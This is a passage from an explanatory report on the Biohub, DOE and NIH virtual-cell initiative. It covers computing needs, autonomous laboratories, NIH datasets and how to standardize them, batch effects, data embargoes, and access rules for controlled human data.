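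Biohub is spending part of its own $400 million on the same technique. DOE's instruments could help by testing Biohub's new methods or by imaging many more cells, but DOE and Biohub have not explained how they will divide the work. Tomography is far too slow to survey thousands of drugs, so it would probably add most to a virtual cell by showing where molecules sit in a small number of well-chosen cells.

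### What exascale computers can do for cell biology

Researchers can use DOE's exascale computers in two ways. One is to simulate molecules from the laws of physics. A program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps.

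That is enough to study a drug settling into a receptor, but far from enough to simulate a cell. Liver cells take about a day to respond fully to rifampicin, which is more than 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps. Even a machine that could move every atom in the cell 1,000 times a second would need over a billion years. The steps have to happen in order, so adding processors does not solve the problem. This is why the partners want a model that learns from experiments.

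Training that model is the other use. A common rule of thumb for models of the type behind chatbots puts the work at six calculations for each parameter and each item of training data. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and reads 2,000 gene measurements from each of a billion cells:

6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (2,000 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations

An exascale computer running at a third of its full speed of 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second would train the model in about ten hours. Researchers would have to train many versions to find a good one, but DOE easily has enough computing power for that. Training the same model on a trillion cells would take about 14 months, and computing time would become a serious limit.

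Over the next few years, DOE's laboratories could contribute more than its computers do, because a shortage of good perturbation data is harder to fix than a shortage of computing power. The partners expect to work with billions of cells before they reach trillions, and they already have access to other machines. The chipmaker Nvidia is supporting the initiative with computing infrastructure and expertise.

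### OPAL and the autonomous laboratory

DOE's autonomous laboratories may eventually help with that shortage. One of the main ones for biology is OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories to Accelerate AI-Driven BioDesign. BER and ASCR fund it, and researchers from Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest national laboratories are building it with industry partners. The researchers want to use living things to make fuels, chemicals and consumer goods, to improve agriculture, and to recover valuable minerals.

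Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show the basic method as a loop of four stages: design, build, test and learn. Suppose OPAL's scientists want a microbe that makes an ingredient for jet fuel. A model has predicted how much each of three new strains would produce and how far off each prediction might be. The numbers here are invented.

| Strain | Predicted yield (mg per liter) | Uncertainty | Yield plus uncertainty |
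|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| B | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Strain A has the highest predicted yield, but the software chooses B because B could be much better. This is a standard way to balance using the model's current predictions against learning something new. The laboratory then makes the DNA for strain B. A robot puts it into the microbes, moves them to small wells with food, and takes samples as they grow. An instrument measures 48 milligrams per liter, with an error of about 5.

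The model now has to combine its prediction with the measurement. It gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

new estimate = 36 + [10<sup>2</sup> / (10<sup>2</sup> + 5<sup>2</sup>)] × (48 − 36) = 45.6

The uncertainty falls from 10 to about 4.5. In a real system, programmers would retrain the model on the result, which would also change its predictions for similar strains that nobody has made. The software then chooses the next experiment. Since robots can work at night and test hundreds of strains in parallel, the loop could repeat many times before a human team finished planning its second experiment.

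A laboratory collecting data for a virtual cell would need to choose its experiments differently. OPAL's software could skip strain C, because C is unlikely to make much fuel. But a general model has to predict bad results as well as good ones, and after the first experiment C is the strain whose yield is least certain. Software designed to improve the model would therefore test C next. If DOE reused data from a search for productive microbes, the model would have little data on the less productive ones.

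OPAL was not yet fully autonomous when Berkeley Lab described it. The team was only beginning to develop its foundation models, which would "eventually" control AI agents that manage experiments. Berkeley Lab gave no budget for OPAL and reported no experimental results. The model work is part of the consortium for self-improving AI models. Argonne received $30 million for the consortium in December 2025, but OPAL is only one of the consortium's projects.

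PNNL already has some of the hardware. Its AMP2 system, built by Ginkgo Bioworks, automates experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. PNNL scientists believe it will be the world's largest system of its kind, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL*. The department expects it to cut the time it takes to identify, grow and improve useful microbes from years to days or weeks.

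DOE is also funding more general robotics. In October it chose four projects led by national laboratories to build test sites for robots and autonomous science. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (DOE, 2026) describes them as covering a broad range of laboratory operations. They will share $30 million over three years, or about $2.5 million per site per year. *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (DOE, 2026) promises tools that other laboratories and user facilities can reuse. DOE has not linked this money to the Biohub pledge.

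### DOE's biology is mostly about microbes and plants

The projects that DOE selected for the Genesis Mission in July give a good idea of what its biology program, BER, normally funds. Of the 58 projects that BER supports, 26 are about predicting water supplies, clouds and weather, and 11 are about critical minerals. Only 13 belong to the biotechnology challenge, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission*. None of those 13 projects' titles mentions human cells or disease.

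Several of them do involve methods that a virtual cell would need. Huimin Zhao at the University of Illinois leads a project on foundation models for metabolic engineering, which changes the chemical reactions inside a cell so that it makes something useful. Jennifer Brophy at Stanford is using AI to design programs of gene activity in plants. Farren Isaacs at Yale leads work on designing whole genomes. Roseanna Zia's project at the University of Missouri is the closest to a virtual cell. She and partners including the J. Craig Venter Institute and Nvidia are trying to design synthetic cells simple enough to model on a computer.

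Two of the 12 larger awards from October also fund biology. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its present size and use it to train AI models. The Department of Energy wants to use the models to develop hardier crops and better microbes. The University of Washington will build AI tools for designing enzymes.

These choices follow from BER's purpose. In the Department of Energy's *Envisioning Frontiers in AI and Computing for Biological Research Workshop Report* (2026), BER describes its research as leading to solutions for energy and national security, and does not include human health in that description. The report came from a February 2025 meeting in Rockville, Maryland, so BER and ASCR were discussing how to use AI in biology nine months before Trump created the Genesis Mission and long before the Biohub pledge.

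Paramvir Dehal, a computational scientist at Berkeley Lab who works on OPAL, said there are too few datasets on genomes, proteins and metabolism to train good models, and that the existing ones vary widely and follow different formats. Biohub says much the same about data on human cells. Dehal's team wants to add data from new automated experiments and from decades of results at national laboratories and in industry. Paul Adams, who leads OPAL, said AI could help the team choose which data to collect.

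### What would carry over to human cells

The same drug can act differently in a microbe and a person. Rifampicin kills tuberculosis bacteria by blocking the enzyme that copies their genes into RNA. In human liver cells, it has little effect on the corresponding enzyme and switches on the gene *CYP3A4* through a receptor that bacteria don't have. A model trained on bacteria would learn that rifampicin stops a cell from making RNA, which would be wrong for nearly every gene in a liver cell.

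Results from yeast and plants are more useful, because their cells have a nucleus and share many basic genes with human cells. A model could learn from them about processes such as copying DNA or disposing of damaged proteins, but it would learn little about immune cells, nerve cells or how a tumor affects the tissue around it. DOE's microbe data is therefore a poor substitute for human measurements, even if Biohub converts it all to the same format.

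DOE's X-ray beams and mass spectrometers, however, work equally well on human and bacterial proteins, and its computers can train models on either kind of data. Its RNA structures could also help, since the same physical forces fold RNA in crops and in people. DOE's laboratories have contributed to biomedicine before, although it was not their main business. They sequenced three human chromosomes and later ran cancer models for NIH.

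Laboratory robots would need more adaptation. AMP2 handles microbes that live without oxygen, but human cells need it. Each round of the loop would also take longer, because many bacteria divide in under an hour, while human cells often take a day and many mature ones don't divide at all. The sequencing chemistry would change too, since standard single-cell kits catch RNA by a tail that most bacterial RNA lacks.

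The robots could still be very useful for testing drugs, because each drug needs its own well. The first section's example of a thousand drugs at three doses in a hundred cell types requires 300,000 wells. That would fill 782 common 384-well plates, which a laboratory processing ten a day would finish in about 11 weeks. Sequencing 100 cells per well, or 30 million in total, would cost $1.5 million at five cents per cell. Repeats, untreated controls and staff would raise the cost several times over, but DOE could afford many such experiments with $100 million a year.

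The harder part would be finding a hundred kinds of human cells that survive in the wells and still behave as they do in the body. DOE has gained little experience with that from its energy research. It would need cells and advice from hospitals, medical researchers or NIH, and would have to agree with them on which cells to test before programming the robots.

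## October 2026: What NIH contributes

NIH has the human data that DOE's biology program mostly lacks. For decades, researchers have deposited measurements of human tissues, tumors and cultured cells in NIH's archives. In the October agreement, NIH promised to help turn some of this data into training data for cell models, but it did not promise any new experiments.

### The terms of NIH's contribution

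NIH will coordinate the contribution of existing datasets, repositories and knowledge bases, and Biohub will help standardize them. A repository stores the files that researchers deposit, while a knowledge base collects established facts, such as which proteins a drug binds to. NIH limits the standardization to "appropriate datasets", so it can decide what to include.

The figure of more than $500 million in earlier federal spending comes from Biohub, and NIH gives no sum in its own announcement. Neither partner appears to have published a list of the datasets or explained how the figure was calculated. NIH names only two broad sources: the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs its public archives, and the NIH Common Fund, which pays for projects that span several of the agency's institutes.

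The partners most likely reached $500 million by adding up the budgets of a few relevant programs. The figure cannot be the cost of everything in these collections. NCBI's main archive of gene activity has at least 5 million samples, which would have cost $500 million to produce at $100 each. Sequencing and staff often cost more than $100 per sample, though NIH did not pay for every sample.

Much of the NCBI data was free to download before the agreement. NIH and Biohub can contribute by making it consistent.

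### Gene activity data at NCBI

NCBI offers access to 31 repositories and knowledge bases, according to *Database resources of the National Center for Biotechnology Information in 2025* (2025). They include PubMed, an index of scientific papers, and the DNA database GenBank. The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO) and the Sequence Read Archive are probably the most useful for cell models.

GEO stores measurements of gene activity, along with data on the chemical marks and DNA packaging that help control it. Researchers typically deposit data there because journals require it, as Clough, Barrett and colleagues (2024) explain in *NCBI GEO*. They therefore prepare their files to support a particular paper, not to train a model.

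The archive has grown quickly. In September 2016 it had 1,936,127 samples in 73,415 datasets, according to *BioDataome*, a project that reprocessed some of them. *Computational models for pan-cancer classification based on multi-omics data*, a 2025 review, gives 5,069,606 samples in 175,825 datasets from more than 16,000 laboratories and research teams. The current total is probably higher. NCBI's *New GEO Series* (2026), a list of datasets published on 10 May, includes one numbered 330,205, though this isn't a count of public datasets because GEO also numbers submissions that are still private.

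Dataset 330,205 records how yeast responds to perturbations. The researchers compared strains that lacked a gene or had been treated with hydrogen peroxide. A model of human liver cells would learn little about rifampicin from these data.

GEO datasets that record perturbations are hard to count because submitters describe their experiments in their own words. NCBI calls the descriptions "very heterogeneous" in style, content and detail. One laboratory might enter "rifampicin, 10 µM" as the treatment, while another might write only "RIF_2" in the sample name. NCBI creates curated records that group samples by experimental factor, such as treated and untreated, but it has a backlog and some submissions are unsuitable, according to its *GEO Overview*.

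Older samples are difficult to combine with newer ones because the main way of measuring gene activity has changed. In 2013 nearly 67% of gene activity data came from microarrays and about 13% from RNA sequencing, according to *Designing RNA sequencing experiments*. By 2022 RNA sequencing made up 70% of the data deposited in GEO, and microarrays less than 10%. A microarray is a slide covered with spots of DNA. Each spot catches the RNA of one gene and glows more brightly the more it catches. RNA sequencing produces counts instead of brightness readings, and it can detect genes that have no spot on the slide.

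Many GEO samples also come from thousands or millions of cells mixed together. With rifampicin, such a sample would show that average *CYP3A4* activity rose tenfold, but not whether every cell responded or only some.

The Sequence Read Archive stores the raw output of sequencing machines, which is millions of short stretches of genetic code per sample. This makes it especially valuable for standardization, because programmers can count the RNA from every experiment in the same way. Arc Institute did this for scBaseCount, which it released in 2025. An AI agent searched the archive for single-cell experiments and filled in their labels, and a single software pipeline recounted the RNA. The first release covered more than 230 million cells.

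### The Common Fund's cell data

The Common Fund has paid for more systematic collections, but they are spread across separate websites. India Education Diary's *UC San Diego and Mount Sinai Secure $8.5M NIH Award* reports that researchers underused the datasets because the data lacked common standards. The $8.5 million award was for a hub to bring the datasets together. In NIH's *Systems Biology Data Platform Leveraging the Accelerating Medicines Partnership (OT2)* (2024), the Common Fund invited proposals for another shared platform. According to NIH (2025), by April 2025 the fund had also launched an initiative to integrate different types of data so that researchers could explore the role of a particular molecule, cell, gene or pathway.

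The programs differ greatly in how much they record about perturbations.

| Program | What it collects | Responses to perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| LINCS | Gene activity in treated cell lines | Nearly all of the data |
| Bridge2AI | Protein maps, voice recordings, hospital records | Part of the cell data |
| Complement-ARIE | Human cell-based tests and computer models | Likely, as the program develops |
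| GTEx | Gene activity in tissues from deceased donors | None |
| HuBMAP | Maps of cells in healthy organs | None |
| SMaHT | Mutations that arise in different tissues during life | None |

LINCS, the Library of Integrated Network-based Cellular Signatures, comes closest to providing the data needed for a virtual cell. It supported L1000, the drug dataset whose two phases agreed poorly in the earlier comparison. LINCS scientists treated human cell lines with thousands of drugs, or changed the activity of single genes, and produced more than a million profiles. To keep costs down, they measured only 978 genes and estimated many of the others with a statistical model. A new model could learn from L1000 which drugs have similar effects, but because each profile is an average over all the cells in a well, it would need other data to learn how individual cells differ.

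Bridge2AI is NIH's main earlier attempt to make AI-ready data. It began with $130 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH launches $130M program to expand use of AI*. NIH made four awards for producing data and three for a center to integrate and distribute it, according to Penn State. By January 2026 the program had released its third year of data, on topics from protein interactions to voice recordings, and critical care records were expected to follow, according to NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026). Only one of the four data-producing projects, Cell Maps for AI, is mainly about cells. It maps which proteins work together, and its experiments include exposing cells to cancer drugs and switching off single genes.

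NIH's Complement-ARIE program supports alternatives to animal testing, such as organoids, which are small, simplified versions of organs grown from human cells. These alternatives often involve adding a chemical to cells and measuring the effect, so they could provide human data that DOE's microbe projects don't. NYU Langone Health and the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks received $25 million to run the program's data hub. NIH is also setting up a Standardized Organoid Modeling Center in Frederick, Maryland, to store organoids and tested instructions for growing them. DOE's robotic laboratories could use both, although NIH has not linked the center to the Biohub agreement.

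Most of the other programs describe undisturbed tissue. Their data is still useful because a model needs to know a cell's state before treatment. *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes learning from many kinds of measurement, at scales from molecules upward. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found perturbation data far more helpful than atlases of undisturbed cells. NIH and Biohub would therefore gain most by starting with LINCS and the perturbation studies scattered through GEO.

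### How to standardize two datasets

Consider again the two laboratories that tested rifampicin on liver cells. Suppose each has posted a file online, and the entries for one treated cell look like this:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Rifampicin | Rifampin |
| Dose | 10 micromoles per liter | 8.23 milligrams per liter |
| Gene | *CYP3A4* | ENSG00000160868 |
| Cell | Hepatocyte | Liver |
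| Gene activity | 200 | 5.30 |

The two columns could describe the same experiment with the same result, but a computer would find nothing in common between them. Biohub's programmers could reconcile them in five steps.

1. **Match the names and units.** Rifampin is the American name for rifampicin, and ENSG00000160868 is the number for *CYP3A4* in Ensembl, a public gene database. Programmers replace both with one agreed identifier. They also convert the doses. A mole of rifampicin weighs 822.9 grams, so 8.23 milligrams per liter is 8.23 / 822.9 = 0.01 millimoles, or 10 micromoles, the same dose as in laboratory A. Some names need repair as well, since spreadsheet programs have turned the gene *SEPT2* into the date 2 September.

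2. **Recount the RNA.** Laboratory A posted a raw count of 200 copies. Laboratory B adjusted its counts for the total RNA detected in each cell and then took a logarithm:

   value = ln(1 + 10,000 × copies of the gene / copies of all genes)

If B detected 100 copies of *CYP3A4* among 5,000, the value is ln(201) = 5.30. If A's cell had 10,000 copies in total, its 200 copies also give 5.30, so the two cells match. But nobody can recover B's count from 5.30 without knowing the total. Programmers therefore prefer to download the original readings for both laboratories and count them with the same software and list of genes.

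3. **Label the cells from a shared vocabulary.** The Cell Ontology, a public catalogue of cell types, gives hepatocytes the code CL:0000182. Laboratory A's label converts directly. Laboratory B's "liver" does not, because the file may mix several cell types. If B measured single cells, a biologist can pick out the hepatocytes by genes such as *ALB*, which they use heavily. If B mixed all its cells together, no label can separate them again.

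4. **Record the laboratory and batch.** Programmers add the donor, the date, the sequencing method and the length of treatment. They should keep real differences. If A treated its cells for 24 hours and B for 48, the model needs both numbers.

5. **Remove duplicates.** A single GEO sample can belong to several datasets. NCBI also exchanges sequence data with partner archives in Europe and Japan, according to *Bioinformatics Goes Viral*, and the same cells may appear again in an atlas. If programmers trained a model on one copy and tested it on another, its score would be misleadingly high. Programmers can find copies by looking for cells with identical counts across thousands of genes.

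Zuckerberg and Chan's philanthropy already has rules of this kind for CELLxGENE, its public database of single-cell data. The published schema, a list of required fields and formats, includes Ensembl gene IDs, raw counts, Cell Ontology codes and an identifier for each donor. Another field marks whether a file is the primary copy of its cells. Biohub does not appear to have published a schema for the wider initiative. Such a schema would also have to cover proteins, images and X-ray data.

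The best evidence that this work helps is still FlowState's second place in Arc's 2026 contest. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the harmonized data, since the team did not also enter the same model without it. Biohub could run that comparison itself by training the same model twice, once on NIH's original files and once on the standardized versions.

### What standardization cannot repair

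Programmers cannot convert a dose that nobody wrote down. If laboratory B had recorded only "treated with rifampin", someone could look for the dose in its paper or ask the scientists, who may have retired or lost their notes. An AI system can search papers much faster, but it can only guess a dose that the papers don't give. Leaving out the dataset is usually safer than adding a false dose.

Raw data may be missing too. To build its collection, *BioDataome* searched GEO for human studies that used the same type of microarray, had 200 to 300 samples and provided the original instrument files. Such a search excludes studies without those files, even if the experiments were good.

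Batch effects, the differences that come from how or when a laboratory processed its samples, are harder to remove than inconsistent labels. In the first section's example of a laboratory that processed treated cells on Monday and untreated cells on Tuesday,

measured difference = effect of the drug + difference between the days

Suppose *CYP3A4* averaged 200 copies in treated cells processed on Monday and 20 in untreated cells processed on Tuesday. Both the drug and the day could have contributed to the difference of 180, and no software can tell how much is due to each. If the laboratory had also processed some untreated cells on Monday and found 26 copies, the day would account for 6 and the drug for 174. Without that extra sample, the laboratory could identify the problem from the recorded dates but couldn't correct for it.

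In 2014, members of the NIH-funded Mouse ENCODE consortium reported that gene activity in human and mouse tissues grouped more by species than by tissue, so that a human liver looked more like a human lung than like a mouse liver. Yoav Gilad and Orna Mizrahi-Man checked this in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data* (2015). They used codes in the raw sequence files to work out that the consortium had sequenced most of the human and mouse samples in separate batches. After they corrected for the batches, the samples grouped by tissue. This showed that the original data could not support the claim, though it did not settle how different the species are, because the correction can also remove real differences that coincide with the batches. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man could discover the problem only because the raw files were public.

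Standardization also cannot fill gaps in the data. About 85% of the donors in GTEx were white, and about two-thirds were men. The lack of ancestral diversity matters even in the rifampicin example. A related gene, *CYP3A5*, makes an enzyme that breaks down many of the same drugs as CYP3A4. Most people of European descent make little working CYP3A5 enzyme, while most people of African descent have at least one working copy of the gene. A model trained mainly on white donors could underestimate how quickly some patients clear a drug. Programmers can give the less common donors more weight in training, but ten donors counted ten times each still provide information about only ten people.

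The data have similar gaps across tissues. Researchers can easily obtain blood and tumors removed in surgery, but rarely living brain or heart tissue. The Cancer Genome Atlas, another large NIH collection, covers more than 11,000 tumor samples from 33 common cancers. It could help a model recognize tumor types, but it doesn't come from experiments in which scientists treated matched cells and compared the results.

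The size of an archive is a poor guide to its coverage. HealthTech's *How NIH Is Translating 70 Years of Health Data* (2026) describes an effort to harmonize 12 petabytes of data from studies of heart disease, lung conditions, sleep disorders and genomics, which different institutes had collected under different standards. A table of RNA counts for a billion cells, with 2,000 nonzero entries per cell at 8 bytes each, would take up 16 terabytes, less than a seven-hundredth as much. But the smaller file would be far more useful for predicting how cells respond to drugs if the cells came from well-designed perturbation experiments.

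New experiments can avoid many of these problems. In January 2026 Biohub, Arc Institute and Tahoe Therapeutics announced a dataset of more than 120 million cells and 225,000 "perturbation interactions", according to Biohub (2026). Because the partners are planning the dataset as one project, they can use the same methods, labels and controls throughout. NIH's older data can add donors, tissues and diseases, but it cannot replace measurements like these.

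### New NIH funding for cell data

In July, NIH promised to announce new Bio Genesis funding opportunities "soon". By early December, no call for cell data under that name appears to have followed. Readers can check this on Grants.gov, which NIH says has been the only official source of its grant opportunities since October 2025. Applicants may need to search there for both "AI" and "SI", because NIH announced on 23 October, in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that it was changing terminology. That notice offers no money or data.

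Some NIH calls overlap with the Bio Genesis challenges but aren't about virtual cells. In *Systems Biology of Infection and Inflammation in Chronic Diseases* (RFA-AI-28-014), NIH invites teams to combine patient records, large molecular datasets and AI to explain how infections and inflammation lead to chronic disease. The "AI" in the call's number is NIH's code for its allergy and infectious disease institute, not artificial intelligence.

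NIH's Council of Councils, which advises on programs that cross institutes, met on 10 and 11 September, less than a month before the Biohub announcement. Its agenda included votes on plans for the next stage of SMaHT, for research software and for checking whether studies can be repeated. No title on the agenda mentioned cell models or perturbations. The council next meets on 28 and 29 January 2027, which would be an early opportunity for NIH to propose a Common Fund program that measures how human cells respond to drugs.

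NIH does not yet appear to have released any standardized data for the initiative either. Rives expects a first dataset by about October 2027, but he has not said whether it will include NIH's contribution. NIH and Biohub could make progress easier to judge by publishing a list of their chosen datasets, with the number of perturbations, cell types and donors in each.

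## October 2026: Who may use the data, and when

Researchers will not all get the data at the same time or on the same terms, although Biohub promises "an open resource for the research community". Companies will have exclusive access for a year to the data they pay for. Researchers will need NIH's permission to use some of the human data, and institutions in China cannot get that data. The partners have published few details, and most of what they have disclosed about timing comes from interviews with Alex Rives.

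| Who paid | When other researchers can use the data | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | After one year | When the year starts |
| DOE | No embargo, according to Rives | Whether DOE's teams will release data as they work or only at the end |
| NIH | Open data now, controlled data once NIH approves a request | Which datasets NIH will choose |
| Biohub | Rives has mentioned embargoes only for commercial funders | The release schedule |

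### A year's head start for companies

An embargo is a period in which only certain funders may use a dataset. Rives told Axios that Biohub's embargo would last a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*. It covers the data that the companies helped to develop, so release dates and terms may differ between datasets, as 朱 (2026) points out in *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*. Biohub plans to approach drug companies next, according to KSL. Each new commercial funder could bring another embargo.

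Biohub does not appear to have said when the year begins. If a laboratory finished its measurements in January 2028 and took six months to check and format them, the public could get the data in January or July 2029, depending on whether the year starts when the measurements end or when the data are ready. It is also unclear whether the three companies can use one another's data, and whether a company can keep a model private after the data behind it becomes public. The question about models may matter most, because a company could release its data on time and still keep most of the advantage by keeping its model private.

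Rives defends the embargo by arguing that the project needs "some incentive for commercial players". Companies could instead pay for data and never release it. Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug design system to unpublished data and methods, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a survey of AI and biology by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. If Isomorphic would otherwise have kept its cell data private, other researchers are better off getting it a year late.

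A year is a long time in this field, though, as the progress from the models of August 2025 to Google DeepMind's CellGemma showed. A company with a year's lead on better data might stay ahead permanently. NTI warns that if the most important data is private, advanced capabilities could be concentrated in a few rich companies. NTI was not writing about Biohub, whose embargoes end, but temporary restrictions can also have lasting effects. Heidi Williams found less research on the genes whose sequences Celera had temporarily restricted.

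Another objection is that outsiders could not check a company's results during the embargo. If Meta published a model trained on embargoed cells, nobody else could retrain it or look for test cells in the training data. The embargo also fits badly with the programme's schedule, because a dataset finished in late 2031 would become public in late 2032, a year after Rives expects accurate models.

Rives's argument depends on whether the companies would have paid without the embargo, which outsiders can't know. The OpenAI Foundation is spending more than $125 million on public biomedical data for AI research, but a foundation does not need a commercial return. A year's delay seems reasonable in exchange for data that would not otherwise exist. The delay would be much harder to justify if taxpayers had paid for part of the work.

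### Company money in a government laboratory

Rives's assurance that government-funded work will have no embargo is clear enough when the money and the laboratories are separate. It would be less clear if, for example, Isomorphic Labs wanted to find the structures of 200 drug receptors at one of DOE's X-ray sources. DOE's user facilities normally offer two kinds of agreement.

Under a non-proprietary agreement, the user intends to publish the results, and laboratory staff may take part in the research, according to Berkeley Lab. At the Molecular Foundry, Berkeley Lab's nanoscience facility, such work is free unless it needs unusual amounts of staff time or money. Under a proprietary agreement, the user pays the full cost and, with limited exceptions, keeps the data and the rights to any inventions, according to DOE. Berkeley Lab's staff do not take part in proprietary research, though at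 the Molecular Foundry they may give technical help that does not involve generating data.

Isomorphic could probably have a one-year embargo under the free agreement, since scientists often take a year to publish. The proprietary agreement would let it keep the structures secret indefinitely, but under rules like the Foundry's it would have to send its own scientists to make the measurements. That requirement would suit DOE's robotic laboratories poorly, because their main attraction is that DOE runs them.

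DOE may also have rights to the data. Data generated at a DOE-owned facility belongs to the US government by default, according to 2023 guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory in California that runs X-ray sources. DOE can waive some of those rights, but must keep a free licence that lets government laboratories use the results for research. DOE's scientists might therefore be able to study Isomorphic's structures during the embargo, while university scientists would have to wait.

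A third option is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a company and a federal laboratory share the work. ExecutiveGov lists such agreements among the contracting methods used for the Genesis Mission. Federal law lets agencies protect commercially valuable results from these agreements for up to five years, so a one-year embargo would be easy to arrange. Government involvement therefore does not rule out an embargo, and Rives's assurance holds only if the partners choose to keep jointly funded data open.

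DOE can let recipients of its Genesis funding keep data private. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, a set of templates for a Genesis funding competition, has one appendix for "Open" data rights and another for "Proprietary" rights, and every agreement includes one of them. A revised version of the templates leaves ownership of inventions made with national laboratories to a separate project agreement. DOE does not appear to have said which terms it will use for the cell data.

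Data can arrive late even without an embargo. DOE expects Genesis teams to publish their data in community repositories at the end of a project, so a team that measured cells in month 6 of a three-year project could wait until month 36 to publish. A company that measured the same cells in month 6 would have to release the data around month 18. DOE could avoid this delay by requiring its teams to release each batch once they have checked it, much as the Human Genome Project did.

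### What the executive order requires of partners

When Trump created the Genesis Mission in Executive Order 14363, he told the energy secretary to write rules for companies, universities and other outside partners. The White House text lists four tasks:

- Draw up standard agreements for joint research, for using data and for sharing models.
- Set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those that come from AI-directed experiments.
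- Apply "uniform and stringent" rules for data access and cybersecurity, covering privacy, classified information and export controls.
- Establish procedures for vetting and authorizing anyone who wants to use the mission's resources.

Trump set no deadline for these four tasks and left the terms to DOE. The policy on inventions will be difficult to write. Suppose a company's model generates a new compound, DOE's software selects it for testing, and a robotic experiment shows that it works. The company and DOE can agree in advance on which of them would own a patent, but their agreement cannot make the patent valid. US law recognizes only human inventors, so a person must have contributed enough to the idea. An executive order cannot change that law, and LawAI notes in its commentary that this one provides no new legal authority.

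The order requires DOE to design partnerships that "maximize public benefit", but does not require it to make data public. Biohub has gone further than the order by promising an open resource. Whether users need vetting will depend partly on where the partners put the files. Anyone could download a dataset from a public website, while users of DOE's American Science and Security Platform would have to go through its authorization procedures.

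Biohub has promised "a single point of access" but does not appear to have named a host. It could copy everything into one archive or build a catalogue that links to files held by DOE, NIH and others. A catalogue is more realistic for restricted human data, because NIH could continue to decide who gets access.

No licence for the combined data appears to be public either. A licence that required only credit would let a drug company train a private model on the data. A non-commercial licence would prevent that, but would also shut out small biotechnology firms. Biohub could instead require anyone who trained a model on the data to share the model, but some companies would then stay away. A credit-only licence is the most likely choice, because CELLxGENE, Biohub's existing cell database, uses a licence that requires credit and allows commercial use.

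### NIH's rules for human data

Because RNA is copied from DNA, raw RNA readings contain some of the donor's genetic variants. Someone with enough of these variants could identify the donor or a relative. NIH therefore puts much of its human genetic data under controlled access, which requires researchers to explain their planned use, get approval and accept security conditions. At repositories covered by NIH's current standards, federal employees review the requests or authorize access.

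NIH has tightened these rules since the start of 2025. Updated practices for managing genomic data took effect on 25 January 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's *NIH Implementation Update*. They require approved users to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information on computers outside the government, which includes rules on who can log in, how to encrypt files and how to respond to a break-in. In September 2025, NIH also set common requirements for the repositories themselves (NIH, 2025). The last of these, on security, data submission and transparency, took effect on 25 February 2026.

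Since 4 April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, under its *Implementation Update* (2025). NIH also ended projects already under way there, according to a spokesperson cited in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. Biohub has invited "the worldwide scientific community" to join the project. Jin Xin, a deputy director at the genomics institute BGI in Shenzhen, told the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that standardized open data would let more institutions take part in AI drug research, according to 朱. BGI could use the open part of the collection but not NIH's controlled part.

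Biohub would also need permission. NIH has separate terms for "developers", who build tools and infrastructure for controlled data, and standardizing datasets would probably count. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), the lead developer's institution must be receiving or applying for federal support. A partner without direct federal funding can join if it signs a contract with the lead developer and an NIH committee approves. Access lasts two years and is renewable. Developers may not sell the data or share it outside the approved project, must report a breach within 24 hours, and must destroy their copies when they finish. They need separate approval for research, which would probably include training a cell model.

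These terms complicate the standardization work because the raw readings that programmers want for recounting RNA are also the files most likely to identify a donor. Biohub could do the recounting on a secure system and publish only the resulting tables, but NIH also restricts data derived from controlled files, so it would have to approve the release.

Merging the data with a company's also complicates publication. Suppose Biohub combined 8 million cells from a Meta-funded experiment with 2 million from a controlled NIH study. When Meta's year ended, Biohub could publish the 8 million cells but not the combined file. The practical solution is to label every cell with its source and terms of use so that software can remove the restricted ones.

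### Can an open model learn from controlled data?

Removing cells from a trained model is harder. Training on all 10 million cells adjusts the model's parameters a little for each one, and the finished parameters don't show which cells changed them. A model can also memorize some of its training data. If only one donor in the data had a certain rare disease, a model prompted to generate a typical cell from a patient with that disease might produce something very close to that donor's real measurements.

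In March 2025 NIH responded to this risk with *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. NIH treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users can still train such models if NIH has agreed to that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must give up the models when the project closes, though they can renew the project to keep them longer. NIH called this a temporary pause and asked for comments on ways to protect privacy. It promised further guidance but does not appear to have issued it.

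A virtual cell would probably count as generative, although NIH's notice does not define the word. The model in the first section estimates the probability of every possible list of RNA counts, so it can generate artificial cells. A simple formula that predicts only an average response might fall outside the rule.

Under the present rules, Biohub could not publish the parameters of a virtual cell trained on even one controlled NIH dataset. It could train a public model on open data alone, which would still include most experiments on laboratory cell lines. Approved users could then train a second version with patient data and keep that version on secure computers. Comparing the two would show how much the restricted data improves predictions.

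### NIH's proposal to control more cell data

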